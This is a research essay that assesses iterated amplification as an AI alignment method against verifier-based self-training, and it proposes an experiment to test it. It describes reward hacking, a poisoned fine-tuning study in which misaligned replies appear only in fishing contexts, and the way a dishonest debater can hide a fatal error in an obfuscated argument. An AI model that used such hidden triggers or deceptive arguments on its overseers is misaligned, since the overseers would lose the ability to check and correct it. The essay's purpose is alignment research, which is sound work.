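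Suppose an overseer carefully compares hundreds of pairs of transit plans and always prefers the one that serves more districts. If that plan is also always the longer document, an X that counts districts and an X that counts pages will give the same answers on these pairs and get the same training loss. The overseer had good reasons for choosing the targets, but nothing in the training step makes X use the same ones.

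The 2018 version of X is in one way harder to inspect than a model trained with STaR, because it returns only an answer. The STaR model also writes a rationale, which may be unfaithful but gives a reader something to check. Developers could train X to write out the overseer's steps too, or use the amplified system instead of X. Either change would make answers slower. Using the amplified system would also reveal only one level of the reasoning, because each sub-answer would still come from X.

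IDA has an advantage against reward hacking as long as X learns by imitation, because there is no test for a trick to pass. But this protection is incomplete. In the shortest-path task, the overseer sometimes chose between two of X's suggestions. A human overseer who did this on a harder task might choose a bad suggestion because it was persuasive, and X would then learn to make more like it. The formula for P(F | pass) also applies here, with approval in place of a pass. The problem would grow if developers used the amplified system to define a reward and trained X to maximise it, as Christiano and colleagues expect in many important applications. X would then learn any behaviour that the amplified system mistakenly rated highly.

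### Whether distillation is safe

A commenter under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* argued that an arbitrary supervised learning step "is not safe", and that making the distillation step safe looked like the hardest challenge for the approach. The objection applies even if the overseer never makes a mistake. Hubinger calls this problem inner alignment.

Ordinary training measures average performance. If X answers one question in 100,000 disastrously and all the others perfectly, its accuracy is 99.999%, and training has almost nothing left to correct. Someone who relies on X for important decisions would care much more about the one disaster. The bad answers may also be concentrated in situations that rarely come up in training or testing.

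Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that IDA used for distillation in 2018. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. None of the model's replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Tests that didn't mention fish or the sea would have missed this behaviour. The experiment shows how supervised learning can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, and it suggests that a few bad targets from an overseer could do disproportionate harm. It doesn't show that training on good answers would produce such a model, because the researchers included the harmful recipes on purpose.

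A reply to the objection pointed to Christiano's post *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. The thread names three approaches from it:

- Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, then trains it to behave well on them.
- Verification tries to prove that the model meets some requirement on every possible input. This is much more ambitious than the work of the verifiers in self-training, which check one output at a time.
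- Transparency means examining the network's internal workings, so that people can judge how it reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

None of these is specific to IDA. Developers could also apply them to a model trained with an answer key or a proof kernel, which needs them for the same reason. IDA might help with adversarial training, though. Someone has to recognise bad behaviour when the search finds it, and on tasks beyond human scale, an overseer helped by copies of X may do this better than a person working alone.

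The commenter accepted that these techniques could help but doubted that the resulting systems could compete with ones built without such restrictions. They gave a 10% chance that building a very capable system with IDA and safe distillation would take a developer at most five times as long as building one by any available means, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had been more optimistic in 2017, when he put the chance at "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as capable as the best produced by a standard kind of reinforcement learning. Both estimates are personal judgments, and the 2018 experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, because they measured X's accuracy on toy problems and never tested how X might behave in the worst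 case.

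## Whether these loops count for or against iterated amplification

The arguments for and against IDA that rest on verifier-based loops are both too strong, because "IDA works" combines several claims that need different evidence. Verifier-based loops have a long record of success, while the experiments on IDA itself are few and small. If the two are versions of one method, as several well-known accounts suggest, that record is also evidence for IDA. Other people take the AI companies' reliance on verifiers as a sign that IDA doesn't work.

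### Accounts that treat the methods as one

The philosopher Toby Ord's February 2025 essay for Forethought traces a single idea to AlphaGo Zero, to Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration and to Christiano's safety proposal. He suggested running this cycle on a language model such as GPT-4o, with long reasoning as the amplification step. He thought this could credibly improve a system's general intelligence, though it was unclear whether it would work.

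Ord's proposal has no overseer, and nothing in the cycle as described checks that the long reasoning led to a better answer than a quick guess. Elsewhere in the essay, Ord calls access to ground truth in mathematics "particularly important for getting the right training signal". For less clear-cut work, Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and lack of detectable errors, which would still require someone or something to score them.

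Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, have a fictional company achieve huge gains from IDA in March 2027. They define amplification as spending more resources on a model's answers, for example by letting it think longer, running many copies and keeping only the best results. They write that AlphaGo "was trained in this way", with tree search and self-play as amplification. (Self-play isn't essential to the loop. Christiano has pointed out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, uses the same framework for single-player games.)

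*AI 2027* also describes early versions of IDA as having worked for years on mathematics and coding, because techniques for amplifying a model often rely on ground truth. In the scenario, models later become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for IDA to improve them at many other tasks. Their judgment eventually replaces ground truth. But Christiano and colleagues designed their method to work without ground truth from the start, relying instead on how a person splits the question.

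In *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the San Francisco start-up Deep Cogito announced five open models trained with what it calls IDA, an alignment strategy it describes as "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". The amplification step uses techniques such as chains of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. According to a footnote, Deep Cogito uses the method for all domains, including those without a verifier.

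Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed in July with larger models and cited AlphaGo as the pattern. Deep Cogito trained the largest model on a signal for its reasoning as well as its final output, to discourage it from wandering towards an answer. The company reports that this model performs about as well as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with chains of reasoning that are 60% shorter.

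Deep Cogito doesn't explain what makes one answer better than another when no verifier exists, which is the main question on which IDA and filtered self-training differ. If the model decides, the method is a form of self-judged training. People may contribute too, since the company's costs include human-generated data. Escaping the overseer's limits also means something different in Christiano's scheme, where X may come to know far more than the overseer, but the overseer's choices still determine what counts as a good answer. The overseer was supposed to keep the model aligned, so a loop without one loses that safeguard.

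### A dispute over the 2018 paper

Oscar Davies criticized how *AI 2027* uses its sources. The scenario's explanation of IDA opens by claiming that self-improvement for general intelligence had already seen minor successes, and links to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Davies pointed out that the paper tested the method on five narrow algorithmic tasks and states repeatedly that it doesn't show the method working on real ones. The paper therefore couldn't support the scenario's later step from mathematics to subjective work.

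Someone replied that the link appears in the opening sentence, about past successes, and that nobody had offered it as evidence for the forecast at the end. Davies granted this for the sake of argument but maintained that the opening sentence is also wrong, because the paper has nothing to do with general intelligence. Another reader answered that any forecast is speculative and that later events would show whether this one was right.

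The reply is right about the purpose of the link, but Davies is right about what the paper shows. It's hard to call small models that each learned one toy task a success for general intelligence, even a minor one. The methods also differ, since the experiment built its targets by splitting questions, while the fictional company in the forecast generates many attempts and keeps the best. Even a much larger success for question-splitting would be weak evidence about the company's method.

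### The broad definition and the narrow one

Christiano has supported a broad reading of the term. In a discussion of a related proposal from DeepMind, Christiano called iterated amplification a very general framework with two parts, a procedure that makes a model more capable and another that uses a strong expert to train an efficient model. Christiano considered splitting a task among copies the main candidate for the first part, but said that many others were possible and that a human wasn't essential. Christiano thought developers would quite likely end up with training of this form even if they never read the proposal, and meant the concept mostly as a tool for analysis. Another participant counted AlphaGo and several alignment methods as instances, and wondered which methods wouldn't count.

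By the broad definition, AlphaGo Zero, STaR and expert iteration with theorem provers are all IDA, so Ord, *AI 2027* and Deep Cogito aren't misusing the name. But the definition covers such different methods that the success of one doesn't show that another will work.

The narrow definition is the one in the 2018 paper, where the training signal comes from combining solutions to easier subproblems under an overseer's direction. The case for building AI this way depends on five claims:

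1. A model improves when it repeatedly learns to imitate a slower, more thorough version of itself.
2. The improvement continues when no external objective corrects it.
3. People can split questions that nobody can check, and do it well enough for the combined answers to be right.
4. Good aims survive both amplification and distillation.
5. The resulting system can compete with systems built by other methods.

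### Learning from a slower version of itself

Verifier-based loops strongly support the basic cycle by showing that a model can learn from its own improved outputs. In Hex, the fast apprentice eventually beat the slow searches used to train its earlier versions, and similar loops have since worked for language models in mathematics, programming and formal proof.

These results depend on the slow version being reliably better, and in nearly all of them a verifier or the rules of a game ensured that it was. When Chaudhry assigned rewards by coin flip, the same training made the model worse.

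It's less clear how far the cycle can go. In a September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Wen doesn't think existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and names the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints.

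Stronger evidence of acceleration has appeared since then. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a November assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI in research. But that loop involves a whole research organisation, with human researchers, experiments and new hardware, so it gives little information about a single model imitating a slower version of itself.

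Strozzi also points out that most loops have a stronger teacher somewhere, such as a larger model or a person, and then nobody can tell whether the loop itself produced the improvement. IDA has a human teacher by design, so an experiment with real overseers would need to measure how much the overseers and the model could each achieve without the other.

### Improving without an external objective

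Loops with a verifier can't show that training works without one. Experiments in which a model votes on or judges its own answers are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Huang and colleagues got clear gains from voting, but in later experiments, models trained by voting collapsed when training continued long enough.

One can reasonably argue that such experiments are rough tests of IDA. A language model learns from human writing, so asking it to reason through a problem is a little like asking a simulated person. Training on its conclusions resembles training on the conclusions of many simulated people, which is close to the idea behind HCH. The analogy is loose, because in a vote nobody splits the question into parts or decides how they fit together.

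*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) comes closer. Its method is meant for open-ended tasks such as research, where even experts may be unable to assess the results reliably. A single base model proposes ways to organise several copies of itself, including each copy's role and what information it passes on. It runs these arrangements and judges the results itself, and an evolutionary search looks for the best arrangement within certain structural limits. The model then trains on records of the work, and the improved model begins the next cycle.

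After two cycles, a 27-billion-parameter model achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much performance per output token (a token is a fragment of text) on four public benchmarks. A student model trained on records of group work also outperformed one trained on a single agent's work, even though the second had 1.4 times as many training tokens.

This is encouraging for the idea that a model can learn from organised copies of itself without an answer key. But performance per token measures efficiency, and a model that keeps its score at 60 while shortening its answers from 3,000 tokens to 2,000 improves it by a factor of 1.5 without giving better answers. Two cycles are also too few to rule out a later collapse, since the vote-trained models showed no sign of trouble for hundreds of steps before collapsing. Because the model chooses both how to divide the work and which attempts win, the method is IDA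 only in the broad sense.

The 2018 experiment remains the more direct evidence. It worked without scoring any of X's answers, but it relied on guaranteed lookups and an overseer that made no mistakes.

### Questions that nobody can check

Verifier-based loops give almost no evidence about whether iterated amplification works on questions that nobody can check, because they train only on outputs that something has checked. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits theorems into lemmas, but Lean then checks every lemma and how the lemmas fit together, whereas iterated amplification has to work without such a checker.

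Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found a serious obstacle to this while testing debate, a related alignment method in which two debaters argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides who wins. The complete justification for an answer might be a tree of claims far too large for anyone to read. The debaters were meant to guide the judge to the weakest claims, so that the judge could trust the whole tree after checking a small part of it. Christiano thinks debate and IDA are so closely related that probably either both will work or neither will.

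In the tests, people played the debaters and judges, and argued about physics questions involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one didn't know where the mistake was and could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. The judge may have no way to tell the two cases apart, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

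Barnes and Christiano's simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody had found. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no such factors chooses a number X and claims there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges, and nearly all the resulting claims will be true.

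Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a correct proof should be much easier to check than a search for factors. Their physics arguments had no such obvious difference. Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for making more such arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that this claim supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

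Random checks don't solve the problem when a single mistake invalidates the whole argument. Suppose that an argument has 10,000 steps, and a judge checks some of them at random and recognises every flawed step it checks. The table gives the chance that the judge finds at least one flaw.

| Steps checked | If one step is flawed | If 500 steps are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
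| 1,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

A judge can therefore trust a long argument after a few checks if it would take many mistakes to make the conclusion wrong. But honest arguments can also depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano describe two honest argument trees that each had around 30 claims when less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater. Even if 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are.

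Barnes and Christiano believe that the problem might be an important limitation for IDA as well. In IDA, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions that the model can't answer. For example, an overseer might want to know whether a new metro line would relieve a crowded central station. The overseer asks X how many passengers would switch lines, and the answer depends on hundreds of further questions about journey times, house prices and employers. If one answer deep in the tree wrongly assumes that a large office district will stay where it is, the conclusion may be wrong. The overseer sees only the top few answers, which all sound sensible, and a good decomposition could look the same to the overseer.

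This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the overseer. X only has to give a plausible answer to a question it doesn't understand. If the other replies are consistent with that answer, the overseer has no reason to object.

A proof kernel avoids this difficulty because it checks all 10,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about debate. With enough computing power to check that many steps, they write, both debaters could write out their whole proofs and a trained model could look for flaws. Debate and IDA were meant to help with arguments too large to check this way.

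Barnes and Christiano also express the loss in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An early result suggested that debaters with unlimited computing power could let a judge with limited time settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, including some that may need exponentially long chains of reasoning. When debaters have realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano think that people can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly the claims for which someone can write a complete proof short enough to check. Formal theorem proving deals only with such claims, so its success doesn't show that people can trust conclusions outside MA.

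They expect the problem to matter in practice because much expert knowledge doesn't come with a proof. An experienced physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to explain it in steps a layperson could verify. A trained model may have picked up the same kind of knowledge from patterns in data.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states the problem more precisely: a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. The paper offers a partial remedy by proving that debate can work with limited debaters when there is a human-verifiable record of reasonable length. It leaves open whether an honest debater could always succeed without such a record.

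*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one estimate and must say whether it is too high or too low. Under these rules, an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument. But a correct argument is guaranteed to win only if it is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion.

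The new rules protect the judge from accepting false conclusions, but the judge may still be unable to accept some true ones. These are likely to include conclusions that depend on long honest arguments in which every step matters. That would be safe but not very useful for a system meant to answer hard questions.

### Whether good aims survive

In the discussion of the broad framework, Christiano based his hope that IDA produces aligned systems on three conditions: amplification must preserve alignment, distillation must preserve it too, which requires the expert to be "smart enough" compared with the model it trains, and amplification must produce experts that are smart enough. AlphaGo Zero and the language-model loops provide evidence for the third condition, since they show that slow systems can keep teaching fast ones. They don't test whether either step preserves alignment. The reward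 hacking in some verifier-based training doesn't settle that question either, because it exploits tests that IDA doesn't use when it distills by imitation.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on repeated imitation on its own. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on text from its predecessor to see whether the trait would grow. With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually stayed about the same or faded. In similar experiments with free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

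Small changes to the initial training set could also stop a trait from growing. With 24 examples, superstitious optimism increased over several cycles, but with 26 it almost disappeared. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent. One model reached nearly the maximum score for optimism by writing mostly rows of lucky emojis.

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each cycle they trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original model in each cycle mostly prevented this.

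This is mildly good news for IDA, because repeated imitation doesn't seem to exaggerate a model's flaws by default. But IDA also needs good aims to last, so it would be a failure if honesty or care for the overseer's wishes faded. The experiment had no amplification step, so it couldn't test whether combining many copies changes their aims. The traits were also easy to see in ordinary conversation, whereas the hardest problem with distillation is behaviour that almost never appears in tests. The training differed somewhat too, since the 2018 experiment kept updating one model, while the fine-tuned models here started afresh in each cycle.

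### Whether the result can compete

A safe training method is of limited use if it costs so much that developers choose something else. The 2018 experiment is somewhat encouraging because OpenAI found IDA competitive with supervised learning on the toy tasks. But the experiment compared two ways of training the same small model, so it doesn't show that a system with human overseers could keep up with the best systems built by any method.

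Deep Cogito's results support competitiveness in the broad sense. The company says it trained eight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, for less than $3.5 million in total. It judged the largest to be about as good as the best open models of July 2025 and somewhat behind the best closed ones. But its first models started from pre-trained Llama and Qwen models, so other companies had already paid for the most expensive stage. And nothing in the announcements suggests that Deep Cogito used the extra measures that make it hard for narrow IDA to compete, such as overseers who split questions or restrictions to make distillation safe.

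Those restrictions worried Ofer, the commenter under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* who estimated how much longer a safe system would take to build. Ofer's estimates used a narrow definition of IDA, in which distillation consists of supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. Under Ofer's broadest definition, IDA could mean making stronger and stronger safe systems with every available tool, including a room of researchers with a whiteboard. Another safe method could then hardly outperform IDA, because any better method would become part of it.

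Ofer argued that replacing safe distillation with the most powerful learning method available, safe or not, should produce a more capable system. Wei Dai, another commenter, agreed that someone who optimises only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who also has to optimise for safety. This is a good reason to expect safe distillation to produce a less capable system, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be. RLVR works so well that it has probably widened the gap in mathematics and programming. IDA doesn't need to win in those fields, though, because they already have an external measure of success. For a choice between transit plans, IDA would compete with training on people's preferences, written rubrics or proxies such as rider satisfaction, and RLVR's success in mathematics doesn't show how IDA would compare with those methods.

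### The argument against IDA from companies' choices

Wei Dai later raised the opposite inference, as a question about whether an impression was wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models have learned from almost everything that people have written.
2. If iterated amplification could then raise their abilities to any level, AI companies would presumably rely on it.
3. The companies mainly use RLVR instead.
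4. So the models' reasoning isn't good enough to amplify in this way.

Wei Dai asked which of three things might be to blame. Language models might have a flaw in their design or training. Human reasoning might be too weak, in which case even HCH would never have worked. Or no reasoner might be able to reach arbitrary levels of ability through iteration alone.

Each premise needs some qualification. One reply disputed that the models had been trained on nearly all human writing, estimating the world's high-quality web text at up to 160 trillion tokens, about ten times the amount used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The remaining text may not add much, but the premise is too strong as stated.

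Developers rely heavily on checked rewards. invertedpassion describes an industry worth about $10 billion that builds training environments for them. For a task such as a cross-border company buyout, an expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. But many of the criteria are human judgments about good work, so the companies already use more than answer keys and proof kernels. AI agents also speed up the process, for instance by interviewing the experts. The expert is then a little like IDA's overseer, who also works with AI help, except that the expert sets a test instead of assembling the answer.

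The weakest part of the argument is the inference from what companies do to what is possible. A company with an answer key can check millions of attempts with little effort, while IDA would require research into how people should split difficult questions, and probably a lot of those people's time. A company could therefore prefer RLVR simply because it produces results sooner. Wei Dai made a similar point years earlier, in the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*: when a safety approach makes little progress, there is no good way to tell whether the goal is too hard, the approach is wrong, the researchers aren't good enough or the attempt came too early.

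The argument also sets a very high standard, since IDA could be extremely useful without raising a model's ability to arbitrary levels. A system that helped people compare transit plans much better than they could alone would be worth having even if it never improved further.

Some replies to Wei Dai questioned the contrast between RLVR and amplification. A model under RLVR often takes a long time to reach a result, and training then makes it quicker at reaching the same one. That is amplification followed by distillation, so RLVR's success isn't simply evidence against the broad version of IDA, though it leaves the narrow version untested. Some readers of the pass@k experiments concluded that RLVR does no real amplification and so can't drive an IDA loop. But IDA extends what a model can do by splitting questions, which those experiments didn't test.

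Another reply supported Wei Dai's third explanation. Reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and making another observation often takes far less work than figuring out the answer by thinking. For example, suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by nearly a week, whereas a larger tree of people thinking about the old measurements would soon stop helping. The same is true of a transit plan that depends on how passengers will react to a new fare.

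This limits HCH as a tree of people who only think. It limits IDA less as a training method, because an overseer can use tools and look things up, as the one in the 2018 experiment did. A verifier also brings in evidence, since running a program shows whether it works. Part of RLVR's advantage may therefore come from a steady supply of new facts, and an IDA system that can run experiments could share some of it.

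A third reply argued that long reasoning helps only if a model has a good sense of which search paths are worth exploring. It suggested that models could learn to judge this about as well as humans, or somewhat better, from the huge number of easily checked mathematical and programming examples on the internet, but that the approach has limits. Provers have since settled problems that had been open for decades, so the limits in mathematics are further away than the reply suggested. The explanation may still be right about fields with few checkable examples, which are the fields IDA is for.

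Of Wei Dai's three explanations, a weakness in human reasoning would harm IDA the most. Developers can improve a weak model, and an overseer can collect missing evidence. But if people can't split hard questions into parts that someone can answer, the overseer has nothing good to teach. RLVR provides no evidence about whether people can do this, because it doesn't require anyone to split a question.

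## An experiment that would test iterated amplification

Only an experiment can show whether people can split hard questions well enough to train a model. Christiano designed IDA for questions that nobody can check, but nobody could score an experiment on those questions. Researchers can instead choose questions with checkable answers, keep the verifier out of training, and use it only afterwards to score the results. Mathematics and programming are good fields for this test because their answers can be checked, although they need IDA least for the same reason.

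### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan of this kind called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. The goal is a method that people could trust on the first attempt, when no expert is available to correct them.

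Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
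| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The exam group found it helpful to ask the model for many specific facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole, which is somewhat like an overseer's method. But the group also believed some false claims that the model stated confidently. On the 84 exam questions where the group's combined confidence was highest, only 81% of its answers were right.

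The study tests one step of amplification, and the result is encouraging. It doesn't test IDA, because the researchers never trained the model on the answers, so there was no distillation and no second round. It was also small, with 100 questions and four people per group in each condition. (The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who did better alone than the model did.)

### Summarising books in pieces

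OpenAI had already trained a model to summarise novels while people oversaw the task in pieces (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The novels averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. It was trained on summaries that people wrote and on people's choices between pairs of the model's summaries. People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given to summarise, so they didn't have to read the whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

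For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the separate steps, because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Given only that passage, the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. Someone judging the summary against the same passage could easily miss the mistake.

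Training higher up the tree was also disappointing. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on combining their summaries, did about as well as one trained on every level.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific form of iterated amplification. However, a fixed program split up every task, so the study doesn't show whether people can split a question well. They also didn't distil the process into a model that reads a book and summarises it in one go. The final check relied on opinion, although the two people who rated each book agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons between the model's summaries.

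### Keeping back the hard answers

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked exactly. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Their training data included solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a reward model to judge the steps of easy solutions, then used it to score attempts at the hard problems.

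The best seven-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on a 500-problem test, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. Nearly all of its improvement was on the easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a difference of about three problems. The reward model was more useful for choosing among many attempts, especially on hard problems. This is evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems can assess harder ones. IDA instead assumes that people can break harder problems into easy ones, which the study didn't test because nobody in it split a problem.

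Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, came closer to the IDA loop. They taught a 582-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to six digits, directly and by a step that removes the last digit. For 4,821 + 3,164, the step gives 5 as the last digit of the answer and leaves 482 + 316. The model then wrote its own training data. It simplified a longer sum one to five times, guessed the answer after each step and took a majority vote. It kept the result only if a + b and b + a gave the same total, then learned to produce that total directly.

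In this way the model taught itself to add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy, before accumulated errors stopped its progress. In one respect this tests learning without a verifier better than the 2018 toy tasks did, because the model had no guaranteed lookups once self-training began. But the model had learned the splitting step from a script, and that step is always the same, so no overseer had to decide what to ask.

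*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) compared self-training with and without a verifier. Small models learned to find paths of up to nine steps through mazes, then trained on their own answers for longer paths. Without a filter, the quality of the answers collapsed. When the researchers kept only answers on which three separately trained models agreed, the models reached 30 steps, and this worked about as well as having a program check each path. Voting may have worked so well because separately trained models probably share fewer mistakes than repeated samples from one model. This experiment had no overseer either, so any test of IDA has to rule out agreement alone as the cause of improvement.

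More recent work on splitting problems tends to bring the verifier back into training. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split tasks, carry out the parts and judge the results. It reports that the model writes its own scoring rubrics, but learns to write them by comparison with verified outcomes. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) splits mathematical problems by fixed rules whose results always meet certain formal conditions, whereas splits proposed by a model met them 78.4% of the time. Lee and Liang kept the answers out of their training data, but their model judged whole solutions and went through only one round.

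### A proposed design

The following design is a new proposal. It uses faulty computer programs because people can investigate them in many ways, and the final answer is still easy to check.

Each problem consists of a program, a description of what it should do and a report of something it does wrong. The task is to find the function (a named block of code that does one job) that contains the error. The programs have 5, 20, 80 or 320 functions, each at most 40 lines long. A separate team plants the errors and keeps the list of their locations. To check an answer, that team restores the original version of the named function and runs hidden tests.

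1. Professional programmers act as overseers. They can read the description and one function at a time, but they can't run any code. X can read the whole program. If a shop's software charges the wrong total, an overseer might ask X which functions handle discounts, then whether a particular one applies the discount before or after tax. After a fixed number of questions, the overseer names a function.
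2. H′ learns from transcripts of this work and produces many more answers with X's help.
3. X trains only on these answers and on answers to the overseers' subquestions, which it gets in the same way.
4. Training moves to larger programs when X agrees with the amplified system often enough. The researchers fix this threshold, the number of rounds and all other settings in advance.
5. The researchers save X after every round. When training is over, the separate team scores all the saved versions on 1,000 new programs of each size.

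The limit on what overseers can read follows a suggestion by Christiano and colleagues about material such as a hundred-page design document. A person might be able to split a question about such a document into smaller ones without reading all of it. The limit also makes the largest programs too big for an overseer to investigate alone in the time available.

The human work is feasible. At fifteen minutes each, 20,000 transcripts would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more transcripts than their toy tasks did, but H′ could start as a capable language model, which should reduce the number.

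Five versions of the experiment would start from the same model and use the same programs and a similar amount of computing:

| Version | What the model learns from | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The amplified system's answers, over many rounds | How well the full method works |
| Single round | The amplified system's answers, once | Whether repetition helps |
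| Majority voting | Its own most common answers | Whether the overseers help |
| Verifier filtering | Its own answers that pass the check | How much is lost without a verifier |
| True labels | The planted locations | Whether the model can learn the task at all |

The separate team would run the last two versions and keep their results secret until the end. It would also score the programmers working without X and the starting model working without the programmers.

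### What the results would mean

Let a(n) be the accuracy of X after n rounds, and b(n) the accuracy of overseers working with that X. The improvement in the next round is then

a(n+1) − a(n) = [b(n) − a(n)] − [b(n) − a(n+1)]

The first bracket is the accuracy gained by amplification, and the second is the accuracy lost in distillation. If X is right 40% of the time, the overseers are right 55% of the time with X's help, and the next X is right 50% of the time, then amplification gained 15 points and distillation lost 5. Progress stops when the gain and the loss are equal. Measuring both would show whether amplification or distillation had failed.

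In the best result for IDA, accuracy on the largest programs would rise over several rounds. It would end close to the version with true labels and well above the single round, majority voting and the programmers working alone. That would be direct evidence that people can split questions too big for them, and that a model can keep improving on the results without an external objective. With 1,000 test programs, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between two versions, so a difference as small as the one Sun and colleagues found on hard problems wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

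If overseers with X did no better than X alone, the problem would be in splitting tasks and combining the results, the part of IDA that only people can supply. If they did much better but X couldn't learn from them, the problem would be in distillation. The most worrying result would be for X to agree more and more with the amplified system while both became less accurate, which nobody could detect on a real task without a verifier.

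If verifier filtering outperformed IDA, that wouldn't be evidence against IDA, which is meant for tasks where filtering is impossible. If the model couldn't learn even from true labels, the experiment wouldn't test IDA, and the researchers would need a better model or an easier task. A failure with one group of programmers would be only weak evidence against IDA, since another group might find a better way to split the questions.

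### How the answers could leak in

Keeping the verifier out of the training loop isn't enough, because true answers can influence the model in less obvious ways. Nearly all the studies above have at least one such leak.

The starting model may already have learned from a verifier. Lee and Liang began with Qwen3 models whose developers had trained them to reason, which normally includes RLVR. If such a model improves under IDA, it may be using skills it learned from answer keys. A cleaner experiment would start with a model trained only on ordinary text and human-written examples, preferably text from before the output of reasoning models became common on the web. Such a model would be weaker, so the experiment would be worth running with both kinds.

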